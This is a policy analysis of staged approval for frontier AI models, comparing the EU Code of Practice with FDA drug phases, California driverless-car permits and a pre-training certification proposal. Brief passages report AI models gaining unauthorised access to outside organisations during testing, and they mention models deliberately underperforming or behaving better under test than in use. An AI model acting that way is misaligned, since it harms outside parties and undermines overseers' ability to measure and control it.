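The second post-training phase consisted of long programming tasks, which probably explains the jump. The company gives its specialists three weeks with the model. With their tools, it solves ten-hour challenges half the time. The model has crossed the cyber tier, so the company begins the full process early. At the third step, the company finds the cyber risk unacceptable without further safeguards. It adds the identity checks, monitoring and filters, then starts again from the first step. After outside evaluators spend a month trying to defeat the safeguards, the company judges the remaining risk acceptable and puts the model on sale.

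The schedule has worked so far, except that the stronger security was due before the company developed a model at this tier, and the company learned that it had one only after building it. The Code partly anticipates this problem by requiring signatories to estimate when they will exceed the highest tier they have reached, and to act when a risk will foreseeably become unacceptable soon. At 4 units, the forecast of 5 hours on the light test already implied about 6 hours 40 minutes in a full assessment, before any post-training. A careful company would have started improving its security then.

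Some triggers constrain the company more than others. A trigger might require a check before the model gets internet access, and it becomes a gate if the company also withholds access until the result is acceptable.

### What reopens the review after release

A company has to update its Model Report when it has reason to believe its case for the model being acceptable no longer holds. Measure 7.6 gives examples. The model's capabilities may have changed materially through further training, new tools or more inference compute. People may be using it in new ways. Researchers may have found better ways to test models, or reasons to think the original evaluations were inaccurate. The original report also has to list foreseeable conditions that would undermine the company's case, and the company must update the report if any of them occurs.

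The deadline depends on whether the company made the change itself. If the company in the example wants to give its released model a web browser, and this would materially change the model's capabilities, it has to finish a new full assessment before customers get the browser. If an outsider discovers a jailbreak, the company has a "reasonable" time to respond while the model stays on sale. This seems sensible, since a company can delay its own update but not someone else's discovery. However, the risk may stay above the acceptable level for a while, with no fixed limit on how long.

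Serious incidents and near misses count too, including those that involve a "similar model". This can be another company's model if the signatory believes its capabilities, tendencies and access to tools are materially similar. The Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's models may therefore have given other developers a reason to revisit their own reports. A company's most capable models on the market also need an updated report every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable replacement is less than a month away.

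#### Models similar to one already assessed

Repeating the full assessment for a small variation on a model that has already passed would be wasteful, so the Code lets a company compare the new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. The reference model must have completed the full process or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The company must also know the reference model well enough to make the comparison, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

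The new model then qualifies if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, if it scores no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, and if no other known difference would materially raise the risk. It can be slightly more capable if the risk does not materially increase. The company can skip outside evaluation for each risk where the model qualifies, and if the model qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

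This route has two weaknesses. A model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the full process, so later models may be compared with one that was never tested to that standard. Small increases can also accumulate if a model that took the lighter route can itself become a reference, which is unclear. If each model may score 3% higher than the one before, the tenth successor could score about 34% higher than the original. The AI Office could prevent this drift by requiring developers to compare every new model with one that outsiders have evaluated.

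#### How the FDA handles planned changes

US regulators handle changes to AI medical devices differently. Since December 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to include a predetermined change control plan in its application to market a device. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that the plan have three parts: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application.

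For example, the plan for software that detects bleeding on brain scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner, provided it still finds at least 95% of bleeds in a fixed set of test cases. If the retrained version finds 93%, the manufacturer cannot introduce it under the plan. A change that gives the device a new use, such as detecting tumours, would normally need a fresh application.

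The FDA agrees to the pass mark before anyone knows the result, and the manufacturer cannot change it afterwards if an update performs badly. Under the European Code, the company sets its own criteria, and every material change to a released model requires a full assessment. The Code is stricter than the FDA about repeating assessments but more lenient about who sets the criteria.

The American method would be hard to copy for a general-purpose model. Unlike a brain-scan device, which has one intended use and a fairly obvious measure of success, a language model has thousands of uses, and its next update may bring abilities that nobody listed in advance. A narrower version could still work for routine changes. A company might agree with the AI Office beforehand that it can adjust a model's tone or add languages if a fixed set of tests shows no increase in dangerous capabilities.

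### How much evaluation is proportionate?

EU law requires regulators' demands to be proportionate, so the AI Office cannot ask for every test that might be informative. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) explains what this means for model evaluations. Several of its authors, including both lead authors, work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity.

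An evaluation has to be suitable, necessary and balanced. It is suitable if the evaluator can learn enough about the risk from it, which depends on how realistic, sensitive, specific and rigorous it is. A test that every model passes, or every model fails, is not sensitive. An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as informative and less burdensome. The burden includes money, computing power and staff time, as well as intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of the model. An evaluation is balanced if the burden does not clearly outweigh what the evaluator learns, given the current estimate of the model's risk and the size of the company. A burden should count for less if the company brought it on itself, as a developer presumably does by leaving three days for testing before an announced launch.

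Mougan and colleagues compare three ways of measuring whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. In HonestCyberEval, the cheapest, evaluators plant artificial flaws and show the model the sections of code that contain them. BountyBench better matches the conditions security experts work in and covers more stages of an attack, but is harder to set up. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and gives the strongest statistical evidence, but apparently costs the most.

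HonestCyberEval would be a reasonable early evaluation for the invented model once it has used 2 units of compute. It is specific to the risk, and failure is informative, because a model that cannot exploit a flaw after someone has pointed to it is unlikely to find one unaided. It is necessary because the other two methods would need more resources to provide this information. It is also balanced, since little suggests yet that the model is dangerous. CyberGym might take more resources than it is worth at this point, when the company only has to decide whether to continue training.

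The case for CyberGym is much stronger before release. Scores on the light checks have risen, the specialists have found a ten-hour capability, and many more people are about to get access. HonestCyberEval is now a poor choice, however cheap it is, because success on it is only weak evidence of danger. A strong model would succeed on nearly everything, so the evaluator could not tell moderate hacking ability from exceptional ability. CyberGym gives information that the cheaper methods cannot, and the possible loss now justifies the cost.

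The tests therefore support a schedule of increasing effort, but one based on estimated risk and only indirectly on the stage of development. Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with low-effort methods and moving to demanding ones when the results are inconclusive or worrying, until the evaluators are confident enough. A model that does well on the low-effort test at 2 units should also get the demanding one at 2 units. Companies at the frontier may need to skip the low-effort test. Given what Mythos Preview could already do, Anthropic would probably learn very little about that model's successors from a test that points them to the flaw.

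How much an evaluator has to learn, and how much burden that is worth, is still a matter of judgment. The paper offers no common scale for comparing the two and lists this as an open research problem. The Code's precautionary recital favours more testing where the science is poor.

### Where light checks can fail

Light checks are useful only if they rarely clear a dangerous model. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its half-trained model has reached a dangerous tier, and it runs a capability test that takes an afternoon. A model below the tier clearly fails this test 70% of the time, and a model that has reached the tier does so only 5% of the time. If the company's model clearly fails, the chance that it has reached the tier falls from 10% to about 0.8%.

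Now suppose the evaluators used poor prompts and basic tools, so that a model above the tier fails 40% of the time. The same failure then lowers the chance that the model is above the tier only to about 6%. The company sees the same result in both cases and can't tell which one it is in. In the full assessment, companies must use strong methods to bring out a model's abilities and must try to minimise the risk that it deliberately underperforms. Neither requirement applies to the light checks.

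A developer can measure the gap between light and full testing and allow for it, but a margin based on the last model can be too small for the next one, especially if newer models benefit more from good tools. The company in the example set its alarm at six hours instead of eight because its previous model did a third better under full testing. The new model scored 7 hours on the light test and 10 in the fuller evaluation, a gap of 43%. If the gap was already that large after the first post-training phase, the model's true level was then about 8.3 hours, and the company had let a second research team use a model above the tier without the security the tier required. The company could reduce this risk by running one fuller evaluation partway through development, even if no light result triggers it.

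Capability can also jump between checks. With a trigger at every doubling of compute, half of an 8-unit run takes place between the checks at 4 and 8 units. A model that becomes dangerous just after the 4-unit check could go undetected until the next one. Compute is also a poor guide to changes that need little of it, such as a short round of post-training or better tools.

METR's template deals with much of this by combining triggers, so a new tool or a new post-training phase calls for a check regardless of compute. A company can also test more often. A light check can only let work continue or call for more scrutiny, so frequent checks mainly produce more false alarms. Repeated checks would be dangerous if passing any one of them could win approval. With ten checks, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The company would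 do some unnecessary evaluation as a result, which seems reasonable if the fuller evaluation takes weeks and the training run takes months.

The objection I would expect critics to press hardest is that developers choose their own triggers.

In the voluntary policies that preceded the Code, OpenAI (2023) planned an evaluation at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic (2023) at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind (2024) at every sixfold increase. Over a hundredfold increase in effective compute, that means six, three and two checks respectively. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned checks every three months to cover later improvements, so the difference in practice was smaller. The Code does not specify which interval is right, and METR's template leaves a blank for the company to justify its choice.

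There are good reasons not to fix the triggers in law. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the experts who chaired the drafting of the Safety & Security Chapter warned that this could soon cover hundreds of models instead of the 5 to 15 companies they had in mind. A trigger fixed in law could become outdated just as quickly. Companies also have some incentive to check early, because a problem found only in the final assessment can delay a launch. That incentive is weaker when a company expects to pass, or hopes not to find anything that would oblige it to slow down. As a reasonable compromise, the AI Office could publish a minimum frequency for checks, revise it every year, and let companies depart from it if they can explain why.

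### Implementation and enforcement

Most of the leading Western developers signed the Code in 2025, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview broadly fits the schedule, with tests during training, a short review before internal use and a much longer assessment before the announcement. Outsiders have a harder time judging whether signatories chose sensible triggers or escalated when they should have. The AI Office gets the full Frameworks and Model Reports, while companies need to publish only summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

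The AI Office also has few people to check what it receives. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The chairs of the drafting group had recommended 100 for the safety unit. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, objects that the most demanding obligations rely on companies' own declarations. It calls for the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results. Such verification matters for this schedule because a company that misreports its compute can also miss its triggers unnoticed.

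The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how companies must provide access and how the Commission appoints independent experts. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models pose systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their risk obligations.

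The first serious test of the European model concerns two sets of incidents from the summer. During testing, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. According to Uuk, by November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response.

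In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It had not announced a fine or ordered a model off the market.

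The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers think this exemption covers testing. However, people familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that even models a company never releases may fall under the Act. If the exemption does cover testing, the Commission can enforce the full assessment before a model goes to market but may struggle to punish a company for poor checks during development. Those checks would then depend largely on companies keeping a voluntary promise.

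## Phased approval in medicines and driverless cars

A drug company in the United States must apply to the FDA before it gives a new drug to its first volunteer, and again before it sells the drug. California issues a similar series of permits for driverless cars. These permits may be a closer comparison for AI than the drug approvals people have in mind when they call for an "FDA for AI", because a driverless car also runs on software that its maker keeps changing.

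### Drug approval, stage by stage

The FDA's public guide *Step 3* describes each stage of clinical research and gives the approximate share of drugs that move on to the next. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives pass rates for 2014 to 2023 from Citeline, a pharmaceutical data company.

| Stage | People exposed | Main question | Evidence required | Pass rate, FDA guide | Pass rate, Citeline |
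|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal studies and first application | None | Is the drug safe enough to try in a few people? | Toxicity in animals, manufacturing details, a trial plan | Not given | Not given |
| Phase I | 20 to 100 | How much can people tolerate, and what are the immediate side effects? | A tolerable dose | About 70% | 47% |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work in patients, and what else does it do to them? | Enough safety data and signs of benefit to design a larger trial | About 33% | 28% |
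| Phase III | 300 to 3,000 | Does it help, and does it cause rarer harms? | A benefit in controlled trials | 25–30% | 55% |
| Marketing decision | Nobody new | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | The full record of trials and manufacturing | Not given | 92% |
| After approval | Several thousand in studies, and everyone who takes the drug | What did the trials miss? | Further studies and reports of side effects | None | None |

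The two sets of figures differ on where drugs fail but give similar overall success rates. About 6% of the drugs that enter Phase I get through Phase III by the FDA's figures, and about 7% by Citeline's. The FDA does not date its figures, and its 70% success rate for Phase I is closer to Citeline's rate for 2006–08 (over 75%) than to Citeline's latest three-year rate (below 40%). *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that success rates across the industry did not change from the previous year.

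Few of these failures happen because the regulator refuses permission. The FDA rarely blocks a trial, and 92% of the drugs that companies submit for approval reach the market. Companies drop most of the other failed drugs themselves, because the drug does not work or a rival's drug looks better. This fits the economic models of approval, in which a company gives up once it no longer expects to meet the final standard.

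Pass rates also depend on how good the candidates are, so a gate with a low pass rate is not necessarily strict. Roland found that 75% of drugs from small companies using AI in development passed Phase I, well above comparable companies, though the group was small and did no better in Phase II.

The review before Phase I is partly strict and partly lenient. A team of FDA specialists has 30 days to look for reasons to stop the trial. They can impose a "clinical hold" if volunteers would face unreasonable risk, if the investigators are unqualified, or if the company has said too little about the dangers. But the company does not have to show that the drug works, and the trial can begin if the FDA raises no objection in that time. The default is reversed when the company seeks to market the drug. It cannot sell the drug until the FDA agrees, and it has to prove a benefit.

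Early in development, the FDA is lenient about how much proof of benefit it requires, and partly about who bears the burden of proof, but it is strict about exposure. In Phase I, only 20 to 100 people take the drug, under close monitoring and at doses that researchers choose from the animal data. Asking for so little evidence is reasonable because these restrictions limit the loss from a wrong decision.

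A Phase I trial limits exposure because a volunteer cannot pass the pill on to a million other people. Carpenter and Ezell make a similar point that a failed drug sits on a shelf with little risk of anyone seizing it for another use, whereas someone can steal a model that never went on sale. Giving a model to only 100 employees therefore doesn't limit exposure in the same way, unless the developer's security is very good.

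Small trials also reveal little about rare harms. If a side effect does not appear in any of n patients, researchers can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. This rules out only rates above roughly 1 in 27 for 80 Phase I volunteers, and rates above 1 in 1,000 for 3,000 Phase III patients. If a million people then take the drug, a serious side effect that never appeared in the trials could still harm up to 1,000 of them. Each phase thus gives the FDA grounds to expose somewhat more people to the drug, but the last step, from thousands of people to everyone, is a much larger increase than the trial evidence supports.

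#### The standards are loosening in 2026

The FDA long expected two successful controlled trials before approving a drug. Prasad and Makary (2026), then two of the agency's leaders, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial would normally be enough, along with supporting evidence such as animal models, results from similar drugs or data from ordinary medical use. The law had allowed this since 1997, and the FDA had already approved some drugs this way.

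An ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one conventional trial, and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two independent ones. Because an ineffective drug is 40 times as likely to pass when only one trial is required, other evidence has to make up for the missing trial, which it may do when the biology is well understood. European regulators accept single trials too, but only exceptionally compelling ones with much stronger statistics than usual. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* reports that in September 2026 their leaders argued against making one trial a rigid default.

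Starting human trials is also getting easier. The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) says some companies have been submitting more manufacturing data than a first human trial needs. It estimates that keeping to "phase-appropriate" requirements can save 6 to 12 months. Asking for less data at this stage seems easier to defend than the one-trial default, because a Phase I trial exposes far fewer people to a drug than approval does.

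Clinical Supply Leader observes that studies done after approval now provide some of the evidence that a second trial used to provide. The FDA has had more trouble enforcing the requirements for those studies than any other part of the process.

### Promises to test later

Moore and Furberg (2014), in *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks*, followed the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Companies had made 85 commitments to study these drugs further. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 (31%), the FDA was still reviewing studies submitted for another 8, and the other 51 were outstanding.

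The record looks better now, though the newer figures measure different things. RAPS's *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* lists 1,147 of 1,636 legally required studies (70%) and 307 of 386 voluntary ones (80%) as on schedule for the year to September 2024. But the FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* counts a study that has not started as on schedule until its start date passes. The agency also never received 101 of the 750 annual progress reports due that year. *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (Al-Faruque, 2026), a news report on research in a medical journal, gives the most favourable result, which is that companies had completed the studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs that had them. That figure counts drugs instead of individual studies, so it does not contradict the older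 one.

Studies done after a drug is approved matter because they often lead to new safety measures. HHS OIG, the inspector general of the US health department, found that about half of the required studies that companies completed in the 2014 fiscal year led the FDA to demand a new label or another safety measure. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a systematic review, cites an estimate that a new drug has a 20% chance over 25 years of leaving the market or getting a new "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Half of those new warnings came within seven years.

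The risk is greatest when the regulator approves a drug early on condition that the company completes a further trial later. Under this arrangement, called accelerated approval, the company can win approval by showing an effect on a surrogate, a measurement such as tumour growth that stands in for what patients care about. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* describes two cases. The FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it slowed tumour growth slightly, and revoked that approval in 2011 after a trial showed that it did not extend patients' lives. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, stayed on the market from 2011 until 2023, although its confirmatory trial showed no meaningful benefit.

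A drug company has a strong reason to finish a trial if it cannot sell the drug until it does. Once the drug is on sale, another trial costs money and might end the sales. Congress partly addressed this problem in 2022 by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before the agency grants accelerated approval. An AI regulator that approved a model on the promise of later research would face the same problem. It could require the research to have started before approval, or let the approval expire if the results do not arrive, although expiry would do little about model weights that had already been published.

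### California's permits for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three permits for driverless cars, and a company normally works through them in order.

The first allows testing on public roads with a trained driver who can take over. The company has to test the car under controlled conditions beforehand and carry $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee. It must report crashes within ten days, and report each year how often the automated system disengaged or the driver took control.

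The second allows testing with nobody at the wheel. The company has to certify that the car can drive itself within stated limits, such as particular streets, speeds and weather. It also has to inform the local authorities, set up a communication link so that staff can monitor the car remotely, and write a plan for how police and firefighters should deal with the car.

The third permit allows deployment, meaning public use outside a test programme. The company must show how it has tested the car and certify that the car is safe to deploy. The car must have a data recorder and protection against cyberattacks, and meet federal vehicle standards or have an exemption. To carry paying passengers without a driver, the company also needs permission from a second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission.

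As in drug approval, the first stage limits exposure and requires little proof that the product works, since a human driver can take over if it fails. The later stages remove the driver and require more evidence. The DMV can also increase exposure within a stage by relaxing the operating limits. When it gave Cruise, General Motors' driverless car company, a deployment permit in 2021, it restricted the cars to certain San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles an hour. By August 2023, Cruise had permission to sell rides across the city at all hours.

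#### How Cruise lost its place

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect. Cruise kept only its permit to test with a driver, the first stage of approval.

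The DMV's reasons included Cruise's conduct as well as the car's performance. The agency said that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at their first meeting and had shown only a video that ended when the car first stopped. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play all of it over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work that December.

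The suspension protected people quickly because Cruise could take its cars off the road. An AI company can likewise switch off a model on its own servers. But California's system also already had an intermediate stage that Cruise could return to. An AI regulator could copy this by deciding in advance what a developer may still do after losing permission for general release, such as serving only vetted customers. Otherwise the regulator might have to choose between a complete ban and doing nothing, and it would probably hesitate to impose the ban.

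#### The rules in 2026

The three permits remain the basis of the system. Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Before then, they could not write a ticket because there was no driver to receive it. Emergency officials can now tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must pass the instruction to its fleet within two minutes.

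In 2025 the DMV proposed a broader revision that would keep the three steps and open them to heavy trucks. It would also let the agency respond to problems by limiting a company's fleet size, area or speed instead of suspending its permit. A company with ordinary cars would have to drive at least 50,000 test miles before moving up from either testing stage.

That minimum helps find common faults but gives little evidence about rare ones. By the same calculation as for drug trials, 50,000 miles without a crash only rules out crash rates above about 1 in 17,000 miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers. No company could drive that far before release, so the DMV has to rely partly on companies'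 own safety arguments and on increasing the number of cars gradually.

### What approval regulation needs

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system where a company must test a product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go on to the next activity. They argue that testing and the power to refuse approval reinforce each other. A regulator can dictate how companies run their tests because companies need the results to get approval. Companies also want to be on good terms with a regulator that will judge their next product.

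The European Code is not approval regulation by this definition, because the company makes the decision. The paper sets out conditions that help approval regulation work for drugs. The most important ones relate to the product, how risk is measured, how visible testing is, and enforcement.

A regulator first needs a product it can define. A drug is a particular molecule, so the FDA can combine the experience of thousands of patients who took the same thing. AI models are much harder to define because customers can modify them. A regulator would also have to decide whether Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which share their weights, are one product or two. This seems solvable as long as the developer runs the model itself, because an approval can name the weights, safeguards and permitted tools together, much as regulators approve driverless cars within stated limits. Defining the product becomes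 nearly impossible once thousands of people can modify their own copies.

Risk also has to be measurable, as it mostly is for drugs. In frontier AI, regulators can measure cyber capability with the tests described earlier, and failures are visible. But there is no agreed indicator for loss of control, and a model may behave better under test than in use. Test results are also harder to generalize from than drug trials. Patients in a good trial resemble the people who will take the drug, but nobody knows how to draw a representative sample of everything people will ask a model to do.

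Carpenter and Ezell compare AI "red teaming", in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, to the stress tests that regulators run on financial firms. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators' stress tests of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Red teams can likewise only try what they have thought of. Carpenter and Ezell also caution that a regulator should not automatically choose the most restrictive response just because it can imagine a terrible outcome.

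The third condition is that the regulator can see whether testing takes place and what the results are. Drug trials meet this condition well, and regulators watch banks even more closely. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and regulators track hundreds of measures for each bank every quarter. By comparison, the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. There are few frontier developers, so overseeing them would not require thousands of examiners, but a regulator that mainly reads what companies send it can easily miss a test that a company left out.

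Finally, the regulator needs to find and punish companies that skip the process. In medicine, insurers help by refusing to pay for unapproved treatments, and doctors control most prescriptions. AI has no equivalent of either, but the largest training runs need so much computing power that they require data centres that are hard to hide. This helps the regulator find the biggest developers. It is less useful against developers abroad or smaller ones, whose costs fall as training methods improve.

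Together, these conditions suggest that approval could work for a few large companies that run their own models, at least for risks that they can already test. Carpenter and Ezell are more cautious. They see enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk as the greatest obstacles, though not permanent ones. The FDA lacked some of its present powers at first. From 1906 the federal government could inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but could not stop a new one from reaching the market.

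US drug approval became stricter after two disasters. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier AI, recounts how in 1937 a company sold a liquid antibiotic after testing its flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. A 1938 law then required companies to submit evidence of safety, but gave the FDA only 60 days to object. After thalidomide caused birth defects, mainly outside the United States, Congress also required proof of effectiveness in 1962 and extended the deadline to 180 days.

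The case for also starting AI regulation lightly and developing it with experience depends on the early disasters being survivable and on people being able to learn from them. The sulfanilamide deaths were terrible, but inspectors could still collect the remaining bottles. Carpenter and Ezell concede that the worst AI risks may call for stricter rules from the start.

### Approval before training as well as before release

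*Certified Safe* proposes two gates for any model a company plans to train using computing power above a high threshold. The proposal mostly follows the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) process for certifying new types of aircraft.

Before training, the company needs a Training Authorization. Its application describes the model, the timetable and how capable the company expects the model to become as training proceeds. The regulator verifies that agreed safety and security measures are in place.

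While the model trains under monitoring, the regulator writes a list of requirements for deployment, called the "certification basis". The company proposes an experiment to test each one. After training, it runs the experiments, and the regulator checks the results. A model that meets every requirement receives a deployment card, which states the conditions under which the company may offer it and the safety measures the company must continue.

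One requirement might be that novices using the model do no better at a set of virology tasks than novices using a search engine. To take invented numbers, the company could propose a trial with 200 participants, and the regulator might ask for 400 because the smaller trial could miss a moderate effect. If the model passes only with its biology filters on, the card would allow release with those filters and forbid a version without them. The main advantage of the scheme is that the two sides agree on the test before either knows the result, as with the FDA's plans for changes to AI devices.

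The review before training resembles the first drug application. Developers must provide a forecast of the model's capabilities and a secure place to work, but they don't have to prove that the finished model will be safe or useful. Capability forecasts are unreliable, so the security requirement probably provides most of the protection at this stage. The strictest evidence requirements still apply at the review before deployment, so requiring approval before training is compatible with a standard that tightens toward release.

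Carpenter and Ezell raise some of these difficulties, including how to write a complete list of requirements and how to find a reliable experiment for each. Another concern in the proposal is that a computing threshold will sort models badly, since a model trained with less computing power can still be dangerous. The proposal also lists unsanctioned deployment as a major challenge. For example, a company could finish training a model and use it internally for research while the experiments are still running, and the regulator might not find out. The proposal recommends stronger whistleblower protection, better tracking of computing power, and tests on checkpoints to see whether progress matches the forecast.

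*Certified Safe* cites only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, over more than ten million flights a year, but a collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025. The count also excludes crashes abroad. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, a type the FAA had certified, crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. Aviation is still remarkably safe, but the 737 MAX crashes show the danger of relying on an applicant to check its own design. AI regulators would be under strong pressure to do the same, because so much of the expertise is inside the companies.

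### Delay, incumbents and open models

Critics of an FDA for AI often object first to the delay it would cause. The three phases of drug trials take roughly two to seven years in total, and an AI model would be obsolete long before then. Delay can also do harm, for instance if cyber defenders have to wait for a model that finds security flaws.

The comparison with drugs overstates the likely delay. Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the cost of approval comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision. Drug trials are slow because diseases progress slowly and patients are hard to recruit. Most AI evaluations take days or weeks, and a developer can run many of them in parallel. Under a scheme like *Certified Safe*, some of the preparation also happens during training. Approval might therefore add weeks or a few months if the regulator has enough staff. Otherwise, models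 could wait in a queue, which would delay their release without making them safer.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, gives another reply in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It argues that approval is valuable for the information it makes companies produce, including whether a product works at all. Without approval, schools or hospitals might spend years using an AI system that does not do what its seller promises. This is a good argument for requiring proof that a system works when buyers cannot judge its quality. It is less convincing for a coding assistant, whose users find out within a day whether it helps, so a regulator could reasonably ask only for proof that it is safe.

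The second objection is that approval protects incumbents. A large company can afford a compliance department, and a regulator that has dealt with it for years may trust it more. Carpenter and Ezell mention that a good reputation with the FDA can make approval more likely and faster. They also suspect that approval regulation may depend partly on the industry concentration that critics fear, because a few companies are easier to watch than many.

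The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, defends an FDA-like approach in *Safe Before Sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2023). It calls for continuous, risk-based review, with the burden of proof on developers and mandatory fees to fund an independent regulator. Fees need not shut out small companies. For example, the FDA can waive the application fee for a small company's first drug. Requiring approval only above a computing threshold also protects small companies. The most capable models already cost more than $100 million to train when *Certified Safe* appeared, and a company that can spend that much can pay for tests. As training gets cheaper, though, a regulator that uses such a threshold will have to choose between keeping it fixed, which will miss more dangerous models, and lowering it, which will cover more small companies.

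Open-source developers have the strongest complaint. Much of the FDA's power comes after approval, when it can change a drug's label, require new studies or withdraw the drug. None of this works well for a model whose weights are public. A regulator would have to judge whether the model would be safe after other people removed its safeguards, and could not correct a mistake after release. The most capable open models might fail that test even if identical models offered only through a company's own interface would pass. Researchers and small businesses that rely on open models would then lose access to the most capable ones.

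AI Now's report accepts that FDA-style rules suit some parts of the AI supply chain better than others. Regulators could apply the approval requirement to the companies that offer an open model to the public, instead of to its developer. However, Carpenter and Ezell doubt that such companies have the expertise, money or information to test a model as thoroughly as the developer could. A more promising compromise is to require approval only for open models capable enough that their misuse would be intolerable. This would still treat open models more strictly than closed ones, because nobody can recall an open model once it is released.

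A country's approval process also cannot stop people there from downloading a model published in another country. The history of medicine is somewhat encouraging about the long run. European countries had weaker drug standards than the United States for many years, but Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe then moved toward the American standard. But that took decades, and an unsafe pill sold in one country did not become available everywhere on the same day.

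## The case for strict review before and during internal use

Lenient early review is safe only if little can go wrong while only the developer has the system. That is usually true of a drug, but doubtful for the most capable AI models, which can cause serious harm before they have any customers. Even a strict review just before release comes too late to prevent that harm.

The case for strict internal review applies only once a model could help an attacker, act by itself for hours, or do a real share of the company's research. A small model that can barely write working code is hardly worth stealing and can't do much damage inside a company, so a light check before staff use it is reasonable.

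### Four routes to harm

The most familiar way an internal model could cause harm is through theft of its weights, which the developer cannot undo. The risk grows the longer the model is used internally. If the chance of theft were 1% a month (an invented figure), it would be almost 6% over six months, which is roughly how long OpenAI used GPT-4 internally before launch. Even a perfect review at the end of those six months could not prevent a theft that had already happened.

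*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists the protections that a highly capable internal model needs, including development environments with no internet connection, strict limits on who can use the model, hardware that stops the weights from leaving, monitoring for disloyal staff, and checks on suppliers. All of this costs money and slows people down, so a company in a close race has a reason to do less of it.

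Insiders can also misuse a model without stealing it. The public usually reaches a model through an interface that limits and logs what each user does, whereas staff may be able to change its standing instructions, connect it to new tools, or use a version that refuses nothing. Kwon and Casper point out that an employee could direct such a system toward harmful ends, either deliberately or accidentally through a badly written prompt. A company can vet its employees, which is a good reason to trust them more than anonymous customers, but each employee can do more with the model.

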